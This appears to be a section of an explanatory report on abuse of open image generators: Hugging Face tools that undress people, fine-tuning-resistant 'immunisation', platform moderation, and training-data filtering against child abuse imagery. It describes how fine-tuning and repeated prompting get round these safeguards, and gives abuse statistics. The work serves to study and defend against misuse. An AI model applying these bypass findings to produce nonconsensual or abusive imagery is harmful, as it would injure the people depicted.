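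Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on Hugging Face that their makers explicitly designed to generate pornographic pictures of female celebrities. The platform's content policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent.

A user doesn't always need a special variant. Hugging Face also has *Spaces*, web applications that let visitors try a model without downloading it. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine image-editing tools that the platform ranked as most relevant on 25 June. Researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked each tool, in plain words, to undress her, and seven complied.

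The result shows that a visitor needed neither fine-tuning skills nor a powerful computer. It is not an attack success rate because, as in the early Grok case, there was little to bypass. It also can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole platform, since the nine tools were the most prominent ones. And it doesn't show whether someone had removed a safeguard from the seven models or they had never had one.

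AI Forensics also set up its own editing tools on the platform, which recorded requests without making pictures. In seven days they received 1,081 requests, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests, about 650 or 61% of the total, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. AI Forensics reports that 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor. The percentages count requests rather than users, and someone who received no picture may have tried several times. People looking for unrestricted tools may also be more likely than others to try a new one.

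Kamachee, Casper and colleagues found in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that a small number of open-weights video models had become the dominant tools for making realistic intimate videos without consent, as had happened earlier with image generators. A handful of developers could therefore affect a large share of the misuse through their decisions, even though they cannot recall a model after release.

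### Models that resist fine-tuning

Some researchers try to prepare a model so that later fine-tuning won't work for a chosen concept, which is called *immunisation*. An immunised model should still draw permitted pictures well and let users fine-tune it for permitted purposes.

During immunisation, the developer simulates someone trying to teach the model the prohibited concept, then adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. For the dog company, the aim is roughly

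$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{u \in S}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{dog}}(\theta + u)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dog}}$ is the model's error on pictures of dogs and $S$ is the set of weight changes that the simulated fine-tuning can produce. The company looks for weights $\theta$ that leave a large error even after the best change in $S$. It must also keep the error on other pictures low. The weakness is that real users can make changes outside $S$.

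In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four defences, three of them on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prohibited concepts were the styles of particular artists. The researchers first used the fine-tuning that each defence was designed to resist, then varied it.

They measured protection by comparing an immunised model with an ordinary one after the same fine-tuning:

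$$\text{protection} = 100 \times \frac{U_{\text{ordinary}} - U_{\text{immunised}}}{U_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

$U$ is the similarity between the fine-tuned model's pictures and the artist's work. If $U$ is 0.50 for the ordinary model and 0.40 for the immunised one, the protection score is 20. A protection score of 0 means immunisation made no difference, and a negative score means the immunised model learned the style better. Even unrelated pictures usually have some similarity, so a perfect defence would not reach 100.

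| Defence | Protection against the expected fine-tuning | Lowest protection found |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA, five artists | 17.6 to 23.6 | −1.5 to 5.1 |
| CLAMP, five artists | 18.4 to 40.1 | 1.2 to 16.9 |
| MIMA, four groups of artists | 15.6 to 25.6 | −7.1 to −2.3 |

Average protection fell in every variation, though some falls were smaller than the differences between repeated runs. Choosing the lowest of several noisy results makes a defence look somewhat worse than it is, but an attacker can also try several approaches and keep the best. CLAMP retained a useful amount of protection for one artist, with a score of 16.9, while MIMA lost all its protection for every group.

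Li and colleagues prepared IMMA for a broader range of simulated fine-tuning attempts, but its protection still fell sharply when the real attempt differed from them. They conclude that these defences mostly resist the procedure their developers anticipated, rather than fine-tuning in general.

*GIFT* (2025) describes a defence that Li and colleagues did not test and that does not depend on simulating a particular fine-tuning method. In its developers' own tests on 26 immunised models, it preserved permitted concepts much better than IMMA and still hindered the prohibited ones. They also report that it resisted a second fine-tuning method, which easily restored the concept in a model protected only by erasure.

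These results are encouraging, but IMMA's protection also carried over from one fine-tuning method to another in its developers' tests, and it still failed under other changes. GIFT's resistance to a wider range of attempts remains unknown until independent researchers test it in comparable ways. Immunisation also protects only the model that has it, so users can download an older version or a competitor's model if it can draw the same prohibited content.

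### What hosting platforms can do

A platform like Hugging Face can remove a file from its website, but it can't delete copies that users have already downloaded or control how they use them. For tools that run on its website, it can require checks on every request and every generated image, as the operator of a hosted service would.

AI Forensics found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. Its lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, said developers could choose whether to add safeguards and many had not, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. The organisation wants Hugging Face to filter requests and scan finished pictures across the platform. This would bring the same errors and costs as filters on commercial services, but those filters do stop many plain requests.

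A platform can also search for models that break its rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* identified many variants from their public labels alone, and a platform can read the same labels. Searching them would catch openly advertised variants, though uploaders could respond by choosing vaguer names.

Testing what a tool produces is harder to evade. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can generate nonconsensual intimate images, and used it to identify Spaces that could. One plain request to each tool would have exposed seven of the nine in the original test. If a tool complied only 30% of the time, five independent requests would have an 83% chance ($1 - 0.7^5$) of exposing it. Such a test could still miss a variant that responds only to an unusual word known to its users. The platform would also need legal permission to test for illegal material involving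 children.

The platform still has to decide what to do with a model that fails the test. Many general-purpose editors would fail without filters, and removing them all would take away tools that people use for ordinary work. The platform could instead require filters on general-purpose tools and remove variants clearly meant for making intimate pictures of real people.

The legal duties of platforms are less settled than those of the people who make or share the pictures. After the AI Forensics report, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content. But French law targets people who distribute such pictures and doesn't necessarily cover a platform that hosts the tools, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*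 (Loupia, 2026). A variant made to undress people clearly falls within the aim of the EU ban on these systems. The ban places its main duties on providers and deployers, though, and it is less clear when a platform hosting someone else's model would count as either.

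## Would removing the content from the training data have prevented the problem?

Data filtering removes the prohibited content before the model can learn to draw it, whereas prompt filters, output classifiers and concept erasure are applied to a model that already can. If the dog company removed every dog photograph before training, the chance $d(x)$ that request $x$ produces a dog should be low for every request, including wordings the company hadn't thought of. Users who downloaded the weights also couldn't bypass this protection by switching off a filter.

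OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* adds that developers can always teach a model something later, but making it forget is much harder. The recovery of erased concepts supports this. However, anyone with the weights can also teach the model something new.

Filtering works best when the prohibited pictures have something visible in common. The dog company can search for dogs. A company that forbids misleading pictures of politicians might have to remove all pictures of politicians, because the misleading ones often show ordinary scenes that never happened. And if users can upload photographs, they can supply a face that was never in the training data.

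### From GLIDE to Stable Diffusion 2

OpenAI's text-to-image model GLIDE is an early and drastic example of filtering training data. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) did not release their large model, partly because it could make convincing deepfakes. They released a much smaller one, trained on several hundred million internet images from which they had removed people, violent objects and two hate symbols. When they tried to make this model draw people, it produced no recognisable humans.

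They also checked the people filter on 1,024 images and found no people in the ones it let through. Finding none in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 images in every 100 million. The model's failure to draw people is therefore better evidence that the filter worked, although the small model was also weaker in general.

The filtered model could still edit photographs, including those of people. When Nichol and colleagues combined it with a version of CLIP trained on unfiltered data, the two models together produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images. CLIP produced such images about as well with another public image model, so the filtered model added little to what people could already do. The researchers also expected other hate symbols to remain in the data, because they had trained their filter on only two that are common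 in the United States.

A generator that can't draw people is of limited use, and later developers removed less. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI filtered out graphic violence and sexual content, which removed about 5% of the images. Most of these images broke no rule, because OpenAI preferred losing harmless images to keeping prohibited ones. OpenAI found that a model trained on the filtered data generally produced less explicit or graphic content on request than one trained on unfiltered data, but it gives no rates.

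According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained this open-weights model on a subset of LAION-5B after using an automatic detector to remove adult content. Some users protested. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, replied that users could fine-tune the model on adult content. He thereby conceded that filtering would not stop a user who trained the model further. He also said that no critic had explained why a company should publish a model that included both adult content and images of children, recognising the danger that a model could combine the two.

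The filter also removed far more than adult content. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate images of people. Within weeks, the company loosened the filter and trained the model further to make version 2.1. The model card in Microsoft's catalogue gives a cut-off of 0.1 on the detector's scale, described as conservative. This is probably the first, stricter setting, which would reject many pictures the detector rated as more likely safe than not.

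Later research found that the version 2 models could still produce sexually explicit pictures, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

### What developers say they filter now

Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that before training, it filters out several categories of nude and pornographic material, as well as known child sexual abuse material, which it identifies with help from the Internet Watch Foundation. One reason it gives is that a user might combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. It also fine-tunes the trained model to suppress certain concepts. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company does not say what share of prohibited images its filters find or how many remain.

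The comparison of 17 open-weights models by Friedrich and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. The overall share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year between October 2022 and early 2026, with the steepest increases for hate and self-harm, while nudity stayed flat. They point out that this pattern would be expected if developers filtered nudity and left other categories largely alone. It could also reflect erasure or other training after the filtering.

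OpenAI, Google and Meta have also pledged to follow child-safety recommendations that include keeping images of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content. Ana-Maria Creţu, who led the study of filtering defences, says many companies publicly support such recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well they work (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*).

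### Choosing what to remove

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues studied whether filtering training data could stop a model from producing child sexual abuse material. Removing only the illegal images would not be enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. Developers have to remove images of children, sexual content, or both. Removing all images of people, as in GLIDE, would eliminate both but make the model much less useful.

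The researchers chose to remove images of children from the training data because "a person under 18" is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. Black Forest Labs and Stability AI concentrated on filtering out sexually explicit content instead, so the study does not directly measure how well their filters work.

For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The glasses replaced the second ingredient, which stayed in the training data. They tested whether a model trained on filtered data could still produce the combination.

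### Detection errors in a large dataset

Researchers first tested more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in captioned images. The best found 93.9% of the children in a sample of about 10,000 pictures of people. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child, so about two in three of the pictures it flagged had no child in them. Another method found fewer of the children, 87.9%, but wrongly flagged only 10.9% of the pictures without a child.

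The researchers then filtered two public datasets. For the larger one, the most accurate method would have cost about $23,400 and taken 33 years if it had processed the images one at a time, so they used a cheaper method that found fewer children. The last row of the table is based on their estimates.

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
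| Share showing children | 7% | 12% |
| Share of those that the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Images of children left | at least 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Share of remaining images showing children | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Commercial models use much larger datasets. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes a recent image model, reports starting with about 10 billion captioned images and keeping about 1.3 billion. If the dog company had 1.3 billion photographs and 3% of them showed dogs, a filter that found 94% of the dog photographs would miss about 2.3 million. To miss fewer than 10,000, it would have to find more than 99.97%.

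The share left behind may matter more than the number, because *No Safe Dose* found that the proportion of unsafe images affected the output more than their count did. If $p$ is the original share of dog photographs, $t$ the share of them that the filter finds, and $f$ the share of other photographs that it removes by mistake, the share of dogs after filtering is

$$\frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

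With $p$ = 3%, $t$ = 94% and $f$ = 35%, the remaining share is about 0.3%, roughly a tenth of the original. Without false alarms, it would be 0.2%, so mistaken removals waste data and slightly weaken the filter. Friedrich and colleagues did not test any nonzero share as low as 0.3%, and nobody knows how well a large model could learn dogs from 2.3 million photographs in such a dataset.

Processing after filtering can also change the prohibited content's share of the training data. *Mage-Flow* reduced the influence of common subjects during training and added examples of rare ones. If the dog company did the same, the few remaining dog photographs might count as a rare subject and have more influence than their number suggests.

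### How many tries a user needs

To measure the effect on output, Creţu and colleagues trained matching models on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset. They could not prove that a filtered model would never produce a child wearing glasses, because nobody can test every wording with every pattern of random noise. They measured difficulty instead, using $Q$, the number of tries that gives a user a 95% chance of at least one success by the formula for repeated tries. They consider a defence adequate against a particular user if

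$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time the user spends changing the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and $t_{\max}$ is how long the defence should last. A user of a hosted service usually can't change the model, so $t_1$ is zero and $Q$ has to be very large. For open weights, the researchers argue that $t_1$ should be close to the time needed to train a model from scratch.

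If the dog company wants its defence to last 20 years and each try takes ten seconds, getting past it must take the user about 63 million tries. Each try can then have no more than about a one in 21 million chance of success.

The filtered models fell far short of this standard. A picture counted as a success if a human rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. The model trained on the smaller dataset needed 12 tries to succeed, and the one trained on the larger dataset needed 9. An automated search for better wordings reduced these figures to 9 and 7.

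Filtering still cut the success rate of a single try by more than two thirds, but a user could make up for that in a few minutes. Koltermann puts the extra effort at up to about 10 tries, so the unfiltered model must have needed about two, compared with 12 for the filtered model. By the formula, this means that a single try succeeds at least 78% of the time without filtering and about 23% of the time with it.

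Filtering also made the people in the pictures look older. Raters estimated their average age at about 15 with the filtered models, compared with between 7 and 8 with the unfiltered ones. The difference was at least six years for every way of prompting the filtered models, after adjusting for the pictures' style and quality. Many of the successes were therefore fairly close to the boundary between child and adult, and a stricter definition of success would have made filtering look more effective.

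### What the small models and the stand-in leave open

The researchers expect filtering to work less well on commercial models, because larger datasets contain more images that the filter misses and larger models generalise better. They point out that the model trained on the larger dataset needed fewer tries. But children also made up 2.1% of the images left in that dataset, compared with 0.6% in the smaller one, and every picture in it was supposed to contain a human face. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from these differences.

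Using glasses as the stand-in may make the task too easy, because glasses are common and change a picture much less than the content the researchers were concerned about. They acknowledge that a model may be better at producing one combination than the other, and they cannot lawfully check. The figure of 12 tries therefore applies to generating images of children wearing glasses with fairly small models. It is good evidence that imperfect filtering can leave a combination easy to produce, but it does not estimate how many tries a user would need to produce illegal material with a commercial product.

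Their models, like Friedrich and colleagues', used a text encoder that other developers had already trained, so one part of each filtered model had learned about children.

### Fine-tuning after perfect filtering

Fine-tuning the filtered models on pictures of children removed most of the protection. The model from the smaller dataset then needed one more try than its unfiltered counterpart, and the model from the larger dataset needed the same number as its own. The difference in average age fell to about three years.

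The filters had missed some images, so fine-tuning may have strengthened something the models had already learned. To simulate a filter that missed nothing, the researchers chose a concept that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have encountered. Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon, first appeared in a game released after the model was trained.

The model never drew Sprigatito from its name or from 20 written descriptions, each of which the researchers tried five times. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. They repeated the fine-tuning with the letters of the name scrambled, in case "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", had helped, and got 85 of 100.

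The fine-tuning result is convincing because the model must have learned the character's appearance from the new pictures. Only one researcher judged the generated pictures, but errors in recognizing a distinctive cartoon character are unlikely to explain such high rates.

The failure of ordinary prompts to produce Sprigatito is harder to generalize to other concepts. Sprigatito has a particular design, so a picture of some other green cat would not count. A general concept such as "dog" covers many appearances, so a model trained without dogs might still compose an acceptable one, just as Friedrich and colleagues' filtered models still produced unsafe pictures. Perfect filtering may therefore stop direct requests from producing a specific design, but not from producing an example of a broad category.

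### Side effects on harmless pictures

Friedrich and colleagues report that filtering did not measurably reduce quality, while Creţu and colleagues found that it distorted harmless subjects. The two findings are compatible, partly because Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of the images, while Creţu and colleagues removed about 27%, including many harmless pictures that their filter had flagged by mistake.

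The two studies also measured quality differently. Friedrich and colleagues used scores that summarise thousands of everyday pictures, such as the FID, where lower is better. The FID was 28.1 without the unsafe images and 27.9 with them. Creţu and colleagues used a similar overall score and found a significant change in only two comparisons. The disagreement appears only in the results for individual subjects.

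An overall score can miss a problem with one subject. If 30 of 30,000 test captions mention a playground, a model could fail on all 30 and hardly change the average. The FID in *No Safe Dose* was also not very sensitive to the training data. The model trained on 100,000 images scored 26.5, slightly better than the one trained on 7.94 million, although another measure showed that its pictures were less varied. If losing almost 99% of the training images does not worsen a score, that score is unlikely to reveal the effect of losing 1.2%.

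Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering images of children out of the training data also affected three subjects that often appear with children: playgrounds, mothers and women. They made 50 pictures of each with every model. Filtering made playgrounds harder to generate with the larger dataset but not with the smaller one, where more playground pictures without children may have remained. Mothers, by contrast, sometimes became easier to generate, though they looked older with both datasets. Filtered models trained on the larger dataset also drew mothers and women more often as paintings or in other artistic styles.

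Wrongly removed images explain only part of this. When the researchers used filters that made fewer of these errors, two of the side effects disappeared with the larger dataset, but new ones appeared with the smaller dataset, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. Even a perfect filter would remove many images of playgrounds, because children often appear in them.

Similarly, if the dog company removed photographs of dogs from its training data, it would also lose photographs of parks, leads and families. Its model's overall quality score might not change, even if customers who asked for a busy park received an empty one.

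OpenAI found a comparable side effect while preparing DALL·E 2. Its filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. In an earlier test, a model trained on filtered data drew almost only men when asked for a chief executive, a stronger bias than that of a model trained on unfiltered data. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters may have been biased.

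The company's solution was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, then gave the picture the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures similar to those the filter removed therefore count for more. After this correction, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values.

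Reweighting could help the dog company restore the balance between parks and kitchens. But it would probably also give extra weight to any dog photograph the filter missed, because that photograph resembles the ones the filter removed. Reweighting also can't bring back a subject that the filter removed entirely, such as a shepherd working with a sheepdog.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the company later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave the model more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. Narrow filters affect related subjects less, but they also leave in more material that the model can combine into prohibited images.

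### What filtering adds to a hosted service

On a hosted service, data filtering strengthens the other safeguards. Suppose filtering lowers the chance that the dog company's generator draws a dog from 80% to 23%, roughly the change in Creţu and colleagues' experiment. If the service's other checks miss 1% of dogs, the chance of receiving a dog in one try falls from 0.8% to 0.23%, and the number of tries needed for a 95% chance rises from 373 to 1,301. That is an increase of more than 900 tries, compared with about 10 from filtering alone in the experiment, and it gives the operator many more blocked attempts to notice. The calculation assumes that tries are independent and that the checks miss the same share of dogs after filtering.

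OpenAI also hoped that filtering would stop DALL·E 2 from producing explicit pictures in response to innocent requests. *No Safe Dose* does not support this, since the rate on safe prompts was about 1% regardless of what the training data contained. However, its safe prompts may not have included the kind of open-ended request that produced violent pictures in ChatGPT.

The benefit of filtering also depends on the category of content. Friedrich and colleagues recommend strict filtering for categories such as nudity, which a model needs visual examples to produce, and other safeguards for categories such as hate, where the harm depends on context.

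### What filtering adds to open weights

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers no protection for open-weights models. This conclusion is fair when a user is willing to fine-tune, because fine-tuning takes far less time than training a model from scratch and worked even when the concept was completely absent from the training data.

The conclusion is too strong for users who don't modify the model. Filtering the training data changes the model itself, so it makes prohibited pictures less likely even when every external check is off. Some of the benefit also survives fine-tuning on safe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues compared a model trained on no flagged images with one trained on 9.6% flagged images. The first model's rate of unsafe output was 9.8 percentage points lower before this fine-tuning and 6.9 points lower afterwards.

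If all widely used models lacked a concept, someone would have to collect examples, fine-tune a model and share the result before casual users could generate images of it. Hosting platforms could then look for those fine-tuned models instead of restricting every general-purpose model. But earlier models trained on less strictly filtered data are still in circulation.
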